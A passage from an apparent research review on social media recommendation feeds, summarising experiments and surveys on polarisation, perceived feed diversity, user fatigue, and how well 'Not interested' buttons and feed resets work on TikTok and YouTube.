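Much of the concern about filter bubbles is about opinions, but the largest experiments have mostly found no effect on them. Guess and colleagues detected no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge after three months of chronological feeds. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes another experiment during the same election, which cut the content people saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70%. This had no measurable effect on numerous outcomes specified in advance. One likely reason is that the average user already saw little of this content.

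In the X experiment, moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted their opinions towards conservative positions, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. For example, 25.2% of those who were moved considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off for people who were used to it had no comparable effect. Neither change affected which party people supported or their affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other.

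Gauthier and colleagues think that the lasting change in whom people followed helps explain this asymmetry. They also acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways a survey doesn't capture, and may react differently to the same posts. The result is evidence that a feed's political slant can influence opinions. It doesn't show whether a lack of variety can, because the algorithm added conservative posts without removing liberal ones.

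Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to a filter bubble in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*. They built a video site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants answered questions about their opinions and returned a week later to watch. They began with one video and then repeatedly chose the next from four suggestions, watching up to five in total. For some people, most suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the suggestions were split equally between the two sides.

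The first three experiments had 7,851 participants, and a fourth brought the total to nearly 9,000 before the work appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. The slanted suggestions changed which videos people chose and how long they spent on the site, but barely changed their political attitudes. This is good evidence against the idea that one evening of one-sided recommendations radicalises the typical viewer. Liu and colleagues stress that their results don't rule out effects from long exposure or on people who are particularly susceptible. They also note that there is a practical limit to how small an effect academic experiments can detect.

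### Hostile posts on X

A ten-day experiment on X changed a different feature of the feed and found clearer effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer before the 2024 election. They used a language model to detect eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. They counted a post as hostile if it contained at least four of the eight. About a tenth of the posts in participants' feeds met that threshold.

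After three days of normal use, a browser extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while comparison groups kept their usual feeds. A week later, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 0-to-100 scale than their comparison group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. The changes also affected people's anger and sadness while they scrolled, but not in the survey afterwards. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

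These two projects differ too much to show that hostility matters and one-sidedness doesn't. Liu and colleagues changed the balance of videos about a single policy in one session, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed the tone of people's own feeds for a week during an election campaign. The X experiment also doesn't show that narrow feeds cause hostility, because replacing hostile posts with calmer ones on the same subjects from the same political side leaves a feed no more varied.

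Neither project can show what years of use do. An effect of 2.1 degrees after a week can't keep growing at that rate, because it would exceed the whole 100-degree scale within a year. The six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues also gives no sign of such growth. Its five rankings together reduced the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by only about 1.5 degrees, although they differed from the ranking tested on X. But the X experiment, with its margin of error of about 2 degrees, could not have detected a shift of 0.1 degrees a week, which would add up to about 5 degrees in a year if it continued.

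Participants in such experiments have also often used personalised feeds for years, so the experiments can miss any influence the feeds had early on. Gauthier and colleagues may have missed such an influence when they switched the algorithm off.

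## Do users notice repetition, and what do they do about it?

People usually notice a large difference in variety between two lists of recommendations but often miss a small one. Their judgements also frequently conflict with researchers' measures of variety. Many users complain that their feeds are repetitive, and some respond by searching for new topics, skipping videos they would normally enjoy or leaving the app. Most of the evidence about these reactions comes from interviews and surveys that did not record what people's feeds contained.

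### Measured variety and perceived variety

Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska (2024), in *User Perceptions of Diversity in Recommender Systems*, compared the two with 216 people, about half of whom judged films and half books. Participants picked titles they liked, and the researchers then generated lists of eight recommendations for each person. They built every list one item at a time, always adding the item with the highest value of:

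value = α × variety the item adds + (1 − α) × relevance to the user

The value of α sets the balance between relevance and variety in a list, from 0 (only relevance counts) to 1 (only variety counts). Participants ranked lists with different α values from least to most diverse. They put 62% of pairs in the order that α predicted, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Even when one list had an α of 0.1 or less and the other 0.9 or more, the figure was only 70%.

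People judged somewhat more consistently when they saw two lists side by side than when they saw them one after the other. Users of a real feed have to compare today's feed with their memory of last month's, which is probably harder still.

The researchers also compared participants' rankings with seven predictors: six measures of variety plus low relevance. Even when one of two lists was more diverse by all seven, participants disagreed 28% of the time. One reason may be that people mean different things by "diverse" recommendations. When asked for their definition, 59% chose a selection of very different items, but 33% chose items very different from what they had consumed so far. Entropy and intra-list similarity describe only the current list, so they can't capture the second meaning.

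People may also mistake irrelevance for variety. In another task, participants saw three lists and picked the one that seemed most diverse. A list's lack of relevance predicted their choice about as well as the best measure of variety did. A platform could therefore make a feed seem more varied by making it less relevant.

How well intra-list similarity matches human judgement also depends on how it compares items. For films, comparing patterns in users' ratings matches people's sense of variety moderately well, but comparing genres does not. For recipes, comparing rating patterns works poorly, but comparing ingredients and cooking instructions works. Dokoupil and colleagues also found substantial differences between films and books, and warn that results from one domain are hard to apply to another. A measure that suits films may therefore be a poor guide to how varied a stream of short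 videos seems.

*Quantitative User Perceptions of Music Recommendation List Diversity* (Robinson and Brown, 2021) found clearer agreement between measured and perceived variety, probably because it compared more extreme lists. The researchers gave 92 Last.fm users six personalised lists of ten songs, three from each of two recommenders. For each recommender, the first list held its top ten songs. For the second, the researchers picked ten songs from the top 1,000 that were as unlike one another as possible. The third was similar, but left out genres that the person rarely or never played.

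Listeners recognised the second and third lists as more diverse than the first, and on the whole they found none of the lists too diverse. They rated the individual songs in the most diverse lists lower but were no less satisfied with those lists. This matters for feeds that score each item separately, as X's does, because a system that learned only from reactions to single songs would favour the top ten and would have no evidence that people liked the varied list just as much.

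The listeners heard 30-second previews in one sitting, so the study doesn't show how they would feel about the same lists after a month. Not everyone wanted recommendations outside the genres they liked. When Robinson and Brown asked, 15% said no and 32% were unsure.

### Why a varied feed can feel monotonous

Suppose Ana's feed shows her two videos each about cooking, football, music, news and travel every day for a year. Its normalised entropy on the ten-category scale is 0.70 each day, which is fairly high. But by the definition that a third of the participants in the film and book study preferred, the feed isn't diverse at all, because it never shows her a subject she hasn't already seen. If all ten videos used the same joke or song, the feed could feel even more repetitive, but its entropy would still be 0.70 because the categories are based on subject and ignore format.

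Ben's feed contains only cooking videos, so its entropy is 0. If he has just taken up cooking, videos about sharpening knives, fermentation and street food may seem to him like three different subjects. He would then describe his feed as varied, even though a researcher would record it as very narrow.

Comparing each day's videos with those of the previous month would reveal the problem with Ana's feed, and finer categories would bring the score for Ben's feed closer to his own impression. Neither change would guarantee that scores match users' impressions. On the news site NU.nl, for example, visitors rated the lists with the lowest text similarity as no more varied than the originals.

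### What people say they do about it

For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of apps such as Douyin and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) between December 2022 and April 2023. Most were aged 18 to 25. Eighteen described trying to make their feeds more varied, and many found repetitive content tiring or annoying. One woman said she had "browsing fatigue" and no longer wanted to open Douyin. Another thought the platform was trying so obviously to please her that it could trap her in an "information cocoon", a common Chinese term for something like a filter bubble.

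In the interviews, users often described watching, skipping or searching on purpose, expecting the system to infer what they wanted. Li and colleagues call this "intentional implicit feedback", which the usual division between implicit and explicit signals leaves out. One man who already saw plenty of badminton videos deliberately spent longer on videos about snowboarding, his new interest. Another participant talked loudly about topics he wanted to see, believing the app was listening.

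The researchers counted how often participants linked each kind of action to each purpose:

| Purpose | Deliberate watching, skipping, searching or leaving | Buttons and settings |
|---|---|---|
| More relevant content | 18 | 14 |
| More variety | 24 | 5 |
| Less inappropriate content | 2 | 10 |
| Privacy | 0 | 2 |

These figures count combinations of an action and a purpose, so one person can appear several times. People who wanted to remove offensive content mostly used buttons. Those who wanted variety mostly changed their behaviour, especially by searching for new topics, probably because a search lets them indicate what they want to see, while "Not interested" only lets them indicate what to remove.

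Some participants had other reasons for avoiding the button. One woman worried that if many people marked a post as uninteresting, it might not reach those who needed it, so she swiped past instead. Another participant considered some dull posts part of the real world and didn't want to use the button to reject them.

Participants thought these tactics worked only some of the time. One woman had searched many times for the anime series *Haikyuu!!*, and her feed kept filling with it even after she moved on to a different series and searched for that. Another searched for exam centres and received posts about good-luck rituals for exams, which made her anxious. A third watched one long video to the end and then had to press "Not interested" on several related posts to reduce the video's influence on the feed.

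Deliberate signals are easy to misread because they look the same as ordinary ones. If Ana skips three cooking videos, she may have lost interest in cooking or may only want a change tonight. A system that wrongly assumes she has lost interest will remove a subject she likes, while one that ignores the skips will keep boring her. Li and colleagues point out that recommenders often treat implicit signals only as evidence of interest, which would mean ignoring skips like Ana's.

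Twelve of the 34 participants had stopped using a platform or switched to another when the recommendations no longer matched their interests or became too repetitive. The researchers counted both reasons together, so repetition may not explain all twelve cases. Some left only temporarily. One man watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, found his feed filled with AI content, and stayed off the app until it subsided. Another participant described taking a break as a way to let the system "cool down".

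Three people had turned personalisation off altogether because they worried about privacy or addiction. All three turned it back on after finding the unpersonalised feed less relevant and less engaging.

The researchers recruited participants through social media and referrals, so 12 out of 34 is not an estimate of how many users leave. They also relied on what people remembered. When somebody says that a break or a search changed the feed, the feed might have changed anyway.

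### Repetition, fatigue and resistance in surveys

Surveys can reach more people than interviews, but they also rely on what people report. For *The Impact of Recommendation Content Homogenization on Users' Algorithm Resistance Behavior*, Xu (2026) collected 323 questionnaires, mainly from Chinese college students, and analysed the 301 valid ones. Respondents rated statements from 1 to 7, including that they always saw the same group of bloggers without having followed them (repetition), that using the app sometimes exhausted them (fatigue), and that they tried to mislead the system, for example by liking things that didn't interest them (resistance).

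Students who perceived more repetition also reported more fatigue (a correlation of 0.26) and more resistance (0.25). These links are weak, as perceived repetition can account for only about 7% of the differences in fatigue and 6% of those in resistance (the squares of the correlations). Fatigue and resistance were much more closely related to each other, with a correlation of 0.56.

Xu also tested whether fatigue and "knowledge anxiety", meaning worry about not knowing enough, explain why repetition and resistance go together. The analysis split the overall association into three parts:

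0.253 (total) = 0.038 (direct) + 0.082 (through fatigue) + 0.133 (through anxiety)

According to this account, repetition makes students tired and anxious, which leads them to resist the algorithm. Anxiety explains more of this effect than tiredness does, which Xu attributes to students' fear of falling behind at a stage of life when they are building up knowledge and skills.

But the students answered every question at the same time, and the calculation assumes the order of events without testing it. A student who is already sick of an app may pay more attention to repeated videos. One who is anxious about falling behind may blame the feed for teaching them nothing new, and one in a bad mood may agree more strongly with every complaint. Any of these could produce similar correlations, and the students who reported the most repetition may not have had the most repetitive feeds.

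Another of the study's findings illustrates the difficulty. Xu reports that understanding how algorithms work weakens the link between repetition and fatigue. In the statistical model, the effect of one extra point of perceived repetition is:

change in fatigue = 1.74 − 0.417 × algorithm literacy

If literacy is on the original 1-to-7 scale, as the size of these numbers suggests, the effect of repetition on tiredness reaches zero at a literacy score of about 4.2. Above that score, the model predicts that students become less tired as their feeds seem more repetitive. Knowledge of algorithms seems unlikely to make repetition refreshing, so the straight-line formula may fit poorly at the high end, or these students may have answered the questions differently.

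Xu recommends surveying the same people several times. That would show whether fatigue follows a rise in perceived repetition or comes before it. If the students also donated their viewing records, researchers could check whether their feeds had changed.

### Clicks that people regret

A feed can stay repetitive partly because bored people keep clicking. If Ana opens yet another video about sourdough and stops watching a quarter of the way through, a system that counts clicks will treat her click as a sign that she wants more.

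In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) use "hesitation" for the uncertainty people feel before deciding whether something interests them, and "tolerance" for carrying on with something after realising that it doesn't. They ran two surveys through CSDN, a Chinese website for software developers, with 5,556 valid responses to the first and 2,879 to the second. In the first, 94% said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In the second, 59% said they felt frustrated or felt they had wasted their time when they spent a long while on something and then realised it didn't interest them.

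About half of survey respondents (49%) complained of uninteresting, outdated or repetitive content. The survey combined all three in one answer, so we can't tell how many people meant repetition. And 70% said they would eventually stop using a platform that kept misjudging their interests in this way, but people don't always do what they say they will.

The researchers therefore looked at records from the shopping site Taobao and the video app Kuaishou. On Taobao, they counted clicks that did not lead to a purchase or to saving the item. On Kuaishou, they looked at how often people watched a smaller share of a video than they usually did. On both platforms, people who did this more in one week were more likely to be less active the next.

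Zou and colleagues interpret this as evidence that tolerance drives people away, but there are other explanations. Someone who clicks on unusually many products one week, perhaps while looking for a sofa, will have many clicks without a purchase and will probably click less the next week anyway. People who are losing interest in Kuaishou for any reason may cut videos short before they stop opening the app.

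An online test gives stronger evidence. A Chinese video service with tens of millions of active users had trained its ranking model to treat every click as a sign of interest. The researchers changed this for groups of 80,000 users over seven days. If someone clicked but watched less than their own average share of a video, the system now counted the click either as a rejection or as a weaker sign of interest. In the second version, training minimised:

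error = −Σ ln p (satisfied clicks) − Σ β ln p (tolerated clicks) − Σ ln(1 − p) (no click)

Here p is the model's predicted probability of interest, and β is a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the person's viewing falls further below their average. So a video Ana abandons almost immediately has less effect on the system's estimate of what she likes than one she nearly finishes.

The share of users who returned the next day rose by 0.67% in one test and 0.36% in another, while viewing time fell. The researchers suggest that people wasted less time on videos they didn't want. In the sleep-reminder experiment, by contrast, better recommendations apparently led people to watch more.

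The test did not measure repetition, so it doesn't show that feeds became more varied. The definition of tolerance is also crude, because everyone watches some videos for less than their own average, however happy they are with the feed. Someone may leave a recipe video early because they already have the recipe.

### Does a feed create an illusion of variety?

Some people may believe that their feed is varied when it isn't. Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026) raise this possibility in *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, based on a survey of 451 Romanian Facebook users in spring 2025. The survey covered awareness of the algorithm, perceived variety of sources, preference for agreeable opinions, and habits of repeated engagement.

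People who reported more varied sources also reported slightly more agreement between their feed and their own beliefs (a correlation of 0.29). If varied sources protected people from one-sided feeds, they should have reported less. Opariuc-Dan and colleagues suggest that platforms may create an "illusion of diversity" while favouring content that people already agree with.

The survey can't show that anybody had such an illusion, because it recorded the variety people perceived but did not measure what appeared in their feeds. Someone who reports seeing many sources and many opinions they agree with may be right about both, since ten newspapers can share a political outlook. One of the questions about variety asked whether people got information from outside Facebook, such as from radio or podcasts, so a high score need not describe the feed.

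The study also describes a group of younger people who understand the algorithm well but score highly on confirmation bias and repeated engagement. The researchers call this the largest of three groups in the abstract, but the paper's figures show that it must be the smallest, with about 7% of the sample, or some 33 people. They adjusted the scores so that the whole sample averaged about zero, and this group's averages are too far above zero for it to be either of the larger groups. The survey is therefore weak evidence that awareness generally fails to protect users. Only 7% of the people who opened the questionnaire completed it, and they may also have been unusually interested in politics or algorithms.

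These surveys recruited developers, students and Facebook users who happened to respond, so their percentages don't show how common any complaint is among the public.

### Boredom and confinement

A user who complains about repetition may mean that the feed is boring or that it is hard to change, and either can be true without the other. Suppose Ana is bored with the five subjects in her feed, but when she searches for astronomy, it appears there the next day. Ben loves football and sees nothing else, and his feed would stay that way even if he started looking for other things. As long as he enjoys football, he has no reason to find this out.

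Boredom is easier to notice than confinement because users only have to remember what the feed has already shown them, without needing some idea of what it has left out. Users can miss even deliberate changes to what they do see. When researchers added or demoted hostile posts on X, most participants did not notice.

Users' satisfaction or boredom is therefore poor evidence of how open a feed is. A better test of confinement is what happens when someone tries to get away from the content they are being shown. Researchers have applied this idea to simulated users and automated accounts by calculating escape scores. The woman whose feed kept showing *Haikyuu!!* after she searched for another series was closer to being confined than the woman with browsing fatigue, although she could still find the new series by searching.

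Boredom may help people avoid getting stuck in a narrow feed. Bored people start to skip, search or stay away, and each of these gives the system some evidence that its model of their interests is out of date. People who are happy with a narrow feed keep engaging with what it shows them, which confirms the model, so the people whose feeds stay narrow longest may be those who never complain.

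## Does pressing "Not interested" work?

Automated TikTok accounts that pressed "Not interested" on every video about a topic soon saw much less of it, and usually less than accounts that only skipped those videos. In some tests, the topic came back once an account started watching it again. On YouTube, the button also greatly reduced unwanted material for automated accounts, but it did much less for real users. These studies all measured how much unwanted material remained, not whether the feed became more varied.

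### Copying an account

To measure what a button does, researchers need to know what the same feed would have shown if nobody had pressed it. Comparing two test accounts is risky, because accounts running identical scripts can end up with very different feeds. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) at Northeastern University reduced this problem by copying accounts. They recorded the messages that TikTok's app sends to the company's servers about what an account has watched and skipped. They then altered the messages to appear to come from a new account and sent them to TikTok. The new account, or clone, started with the same viewing history as the original.

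To check the method, the researchers made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. TikTok offered the clones about as much cooking content as the original account, and considerably more than it offered three accounts with no history. Clones still don't get identical feeds, because TikTok's recommendations have a random element. The team used the mobile app, which avoids the missing likes and follows that Mosnar and colleagues found in browser audits.

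The experiment had three phases of 200 videos each. At the start, an account searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through the For You page, watching videos on the topic in full and skipping the others within two seconds. Cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5% of the feed, and fitness reached 38%. For a baseline account that skipped everything, the feed was 8.5% cooking, 1.5% fitness and 1.5% sports betting.

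For the second phase, the researchers made four clones of the account. Two skipped every video. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested". In the third phase, one clone from each pair carried on as before while the other went back to watching the topic. The researchers ran the whole sequence fifteen times, five for each of the three topics.

### Pressing compared with skipping

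Before the full set of runs, Kaplan and colleagues compared three behaviours on cooking alone, using two clones for each. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not interested". The 4.75% share was statistically indistinguishable from that of accounts with no interest in cooking.

The two clones that pressed the button received 19 cooking videos out of 400, while the two that skipped received 64. Pressing the button therefore led to about 70% fewer cooking videos than skipping, with only about ten presses per account. In a separate check, the software that identified cooking videos missed about a fifth of them, so the true shares were probably a little higher for all the accounts.

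Even the clones that kept watching were shown a smaller share of cooking videos than the 44.5% in the first phase. This may be because the researchers could copy the videos watched on the For You page but not the 25 from the search results. Comparing the clones that pressed the button with the first phase would therefore exaggerate the button's effect, so it is better to compare them with the clones that kept watching.

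In the fifteen full runs, both pressing and skipping reduced the topic over time. The button reduced it significantly more than skipping did in ten runs, and there was no significant difference in the other five. The table also gives the number of runs in which the topic returned after an account went back to watching it:

| Topic | Button beat skipping | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after pressing |
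|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Skipping a video is probably weaker than pressing "Not interested" because a skip is ambiguous. *Understanding and Modeling Passive-Negative Feedback for Short-video Sequential Recommendation* (2023) reports that the videos people skip fall into much the same categories as the ones they watch, so a skip is weak evidence that someone dislikes a whole topic.

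The accounts that pressed the button also sent mixed signals, because they watched each video before rejecting it, but the button outweighed the watch time. Pressing it straight away might have a stronger effect, although the researchers didn't test this. *How to Train Your TikTok*, a blog post from the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends the same routine as the test accounts. Its author suggests watching a trashy video as often as you like and then tapping "not interested", which in the author's experience works better than scrolling past.

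### When a rejected topic comes back

Kaplan and colleagues call the return of a rejected topic a relapse. They counted one when the account that had resumed watching the topic saw significantly more of it than the account that was still rejecting it. Relapses occurred in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after pressing "Not interested". This suggests that the button has a more lasting effect, though with only 15 runs per method, chance could explain part of the difference.

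Some news coverage misdescribed the experiment. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) said that the algorithm reverts unless users keep giving the same feedback, and it also attributed the work to Northwestern University instead of Northeastern. Northeastern's news site, in *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?*, said that rejected topics may reappear within minutes of a user stopping, although the article later describes the test correctly. The confusion about the test is understandable, because Kaplan and colleagues write in their abstract that the topic returns "once accounts cease to indicate disinterest".

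But every account in the experiment that stopped pressing "Not interested" also began to watch every video on the topic in full. Suppose Ana presses "Not interested" on cooking videos for a day. The experiment shows what might happen if she then started watching them again, but not whether cooking would return to her feed if she ignored any that still appeared.

Whether that return is a fault depends on why the user watches. If Ana has changed her mind about cooking, she would want the videos back. If Ben is trying to stop gambling but gives in and watches a betting video, he would probably want his earlier "Not interested" presses to count for more than his watch time. TikTok can't easily distinguish these cases by watch time alone. Sports betting returned less often than cooking, perhaps because betting videos are much rarer and an account can only go back to watching a topic if the feed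 still offers it.

A relapse also doesn't have to mean that the topic takes over the feed. If the account that kept pressing saw 10 cooking videos out of 200, the other account would need to see only about 25, an eighth of its feed, to meet the researchers' statistical threshold for a relapse. A smaller increase would not count, so the runs without a relapse don't prove that the topic stayed away.

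Each relapse result also compares only two accounts. Cloning gives them the same history, but their feeds can still diverge by chance afterwards. The test treats each video as a separate random draw, so it may not allow for enough of this divergence. Some apparent relapses may therefore be due to chance, which may also have hidden real ones.

The researchers chose 200 videos per phase partly because more negative feedback might have left nothing on the topic for the accounts to watch later. A user who kept pressing for weeks might be better protected than these accounts. But the accounts, unlike most people's, were new, had a single interest and rejected it at every opportunity. The recommender may also have changed. Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) reports that investors led by Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle took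 control of TikTok's US business early in 2026.

### What happened to real YouTube users

The largest test with real people is older and took place on YouTube. Ricks and McCrosky ran it for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and published the results in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). The 22,722 participants installed a browser extension, which showed most of them a "Stop Recommending" button on every YouTube video and recommendation. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four signals, which the researchers assigned to participants at random: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". For a control group, pressing the button did nothing.

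Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos: one that a participant had rejected and one that YouTube later recommended to that participant. If the two were too similar, they classed the later one as a bad recommendation. Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations and "Remove from watch history" prevented 29%. "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" only 11%.

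Bad recommendations were uncommon even in the control group, where the researchers estimated that about 23 in every 1,000 later recommendations resembled a given rejected video. If the percentages above applied to all recommendations, "Not interested" would reduce the 23 to about 20, and "Don't recommend channel" would reduce them to about 13. These figures are rough because the assistants' sample contained unusually many similar pairs.

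In *Meager and inadequate*, the report's chapter on the experiment, Mozilla found that the buttons' effect was about the same after four weeks as in the first. Bad recommendations became rarer over time, even in the control group, probably because people's interests and the videos on offer changed. Participants still felt that the effect wore off. "Eventually it always comes back," one told the researchers. Another had removed from their history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week and damaged her bones. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of similar medical stories, along with the original video.

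According to Mozilla's notes on the extension, its buttons sent a "Dislike" whenever the assigned signal was unavailable. This fallback applied to all three other signals, so the experiment may have understated the differences between them and "Dislike".

### Automated accounts on YouTube

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) tested the same controls with automated accounts in August 2022. The study covered four topics: the political left, the political right, the alt-right (a far-right movement) and antitheism (atheism that actively criticises religion). Each account watched 40 videos from channels on one topic, spending up to half an hour on each video. It then used one method 40 times to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. At the start, after the viewing and at the end, the researchers recorded the top ten recommendations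 on the homepage and beside a video.

After the viewing, the topic took up between 20% and 37% of the homepage, depending on the subject. Pressing "Not interested" then reduced that share by an average of 88%. Alt-right content fell from 18% of the homepage to zero, while content from the political left fell from 28% to 10%. In a control group that only refreshed the homepage, the topic's share rose by 32%, though not statistically significantly.

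| Control | Bad recommendations prevented among real users (Ricks and McCrosky) | Change in the topic's share of the homepage for automated accounts (Liu, Wu and Resnick) |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | −88% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | −77% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | −49% |
| Dislike | 12% | −45% (videos already watched), −30% (recommended videos) |

Only "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" significantly reduced recommendations on all four topics. Watching politically neutral news reduced them by 38% on average, but the reduction was significant for only two topics. The result for each method and topic comes from five accounts with ten recommendations each, so small differences between methods mean little.

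No method had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a video. The researchers always recorded these while a video on the unwanted topic was open, and YouTube seems to base this list largely on the video that is playing. Ricks and McCrosky also found that the controls worked less well there than on the homepage. Someone who rejects a topic and then opens a video about it will therefore probably still see similar videos recommended beside it.

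### Why the results differ

"Not interested" came last in one YouTube study and first in the other, although both tested the platform at around the same time. The TikTok audit found a reduction of 84% relative to accounts that kept watching, close to the 88% for automated accounts on YouTube. This suggests that whether a study used automated accounts or real people matters more here than which platform it tested.

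The automated accounts had short histories dominated by one topic, which they rejected repeatedly within hours. Mozilla's participants had their own viewing histories, rejected whatever annoyed them and otherwise used YouTube as usual. Liu, Wu and Resnick point out that some participants may have kept watching videos similar to the ones they rejected, or also pressed YouTube's own buttons. Because Mozilla assigned the signals at random, these habits should have been about equally common in every group. They could have made the buttons seem less effective, but they are unlikely to have caused the difference between the groups.

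A single press also gives a recommender little information about which topics someone dislikes. *CoNRec* (2026), a paper on predicting what users will reject, reports that the next item a person rejected matched their main disliked interest only 7% of the time, and one of their top four 17% of the time. The second figure rose to 48% when the researchers looked at a whole week of rejections. If Ana rejects one video about sourdough, she may dislike bread, the presenter or the music. If she rejects ten different cooking videos, it is much safer to guess that she dislikes cooking.

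The researchers also measured different things. Liu, Wu and Resnick counted videos on a broad topic from any channel, so blocking one channel left many others. Almost all the videos that remained after "Don't recommend channel" came from channels the account had not blocked. Ricks and McCrosky looked for videos similar to a specific rejected one, which often come from the same channel. That would help explain why blocking a channel did so well in their experiment, but it can't be the full explanation, because blocking was still the most effective control when they counted only videos from other channels.

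Mozilla's figures are the better guide to what an ordinary YouTube user got from pressing the button occasionally in 2022. The automated accounts show how much persistent pressing can reduce one topic, and the TikTok audit suggests that this was still possible on a newer platform. Kaplan and colleagues stress that their results don't contradict users who find the button useless. If cooking's share fell to 4.75%, a person who watches 400 videos a day would still see about 19 cooking videos, down from 122, and someone who expected none may conclude that the button is broken.

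On its support page, which Mashable quotes, TikTok promises only that similar videos "will be shown less". Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the Northeastern researchers, told the university's news site that a button that doesn't work as described would be a deceptive design and would break the EU's Digital Services Act. The measured reductions are consistent with TikTok's wording, so a legal case would probably have to depend on how users understand the button.

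### How many people know about the buttons?

Liu, Wu and Resnick also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and adjusted the results to match the age and gender of YouTube's adult users in the US. They showed people screenshots of the buttons, so that nobody had to recognise them by name:

| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted videos | Effectiveness rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
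| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| Not interested | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Remove from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| Don't recommend channel | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

The usage figures cover only people who knew about the control and had received unwanted recommendations, and the ratings come from those who had used it to remove such recommendations. About 44% of people didn't know that "Not interested" existed. Nearly everybody knew about "Dislike", but few used it to remove recommendations, and those who did rated it poorly.

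Users rated "Don't recommend channel" highest and "Remove from watch history" second, the same order as in Mozilla's experiment. The automated accounts produced a different order. This is another sign that Mozilla's experiment was closer to people's everyday experience, but users may have ranked the controls this way because a missing channel is easier to notice than a topic that appears less often.

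The placement of these controls probably explains some of the lack of awareness. On TikTok, people reach "Not interested" by holding a finger on the video or opening the share menu. On YouTube, it was in a menu behind three dots. Mozilla tested a more visible button, "Stop Recommending", by showing it to some participants and hiding it from others. People who could see the button sent about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for people who had only YouTube's own controls. This difference wasn't statistically significant because a few very active participants made the data noisy. Among participants who sent feedback no more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and that difference was significant. The visible button didn't significantly change how many videos people watched.

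Instagram has begun to experiment with more prominent controls. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that the company was working on feedback buttons on each Reel (short video), in addition to its menu for adjusting topics. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, warned that some of the prototypes might not work.

### What fills the gap?

Removing a topic makes room in the feed, and the effect on variety depends on what takes its place. Suppose Ana's feed has eight cooking videos, one fitness video and one news item, and she manages to get rid of cooking altogether. On the ten-category scale, the result could be any of these:

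| Feed | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|
| Before: eight cooking, one fitness, one news | 0.28 |
| Fitness takes all eight places | 0.14 |
| Fitness and news end up with five each | 0.30 |
| The places go to all nine remaining categories | 0.94 |

All three new feeds would count as complete successes in the button studies, but one is less varied than Ana's original feed. The outcome would depend partly on what she watched next. If she responded to every fitness video, the system could build a new narrow feed around fitness.

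Kaplan and colleagues had their accounts skip everything outside the rejected topic to keep another topic from replacing it. But one topic can readily replace another. In the audit by Pecher and colleagues, cooking replaced vaccines, although that audit didn't test the "Not interested" button.

The button can also remove more than the user intended. Ana may be tired of sourdough but still want to see street food. When she rejects her tenth sourdough video, she can't tell the system whether she wants less sourdough or less food content in general. If it assumes the latter, she loses street food too. According to *CoNRec*, current systems typically filter out rejected items permanently, so users can't show that they have changed their minds.

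Liu, Wu and Resnick warn that people could use such controls to shut out opposing political views. Similarly, YouTube responded to Mozilla's report with a statement, quoted by 9to5Google, that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. The argument has some force when somebody rejects every conservative or every liberal channel, but it is much weaker when somebody's homepage is full of one kind of video and they are trying to make room for anything else.

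## Does resetting a feed work?

A reset probably removes outdated interests from a feed, but the feed is unlikely to stay varied if the person keeps watching the same things. This is an inference, because no researcher, regulator or campaign group is known to have run a controlled test of TikTok's refresh or Instagram's recommendations reset. The closest evidence comes from automated YouTube accounts that deleted their viewing histories, and from studies of how quickly new accounts get a personalised feed.

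### What a reset clears and what it leaves

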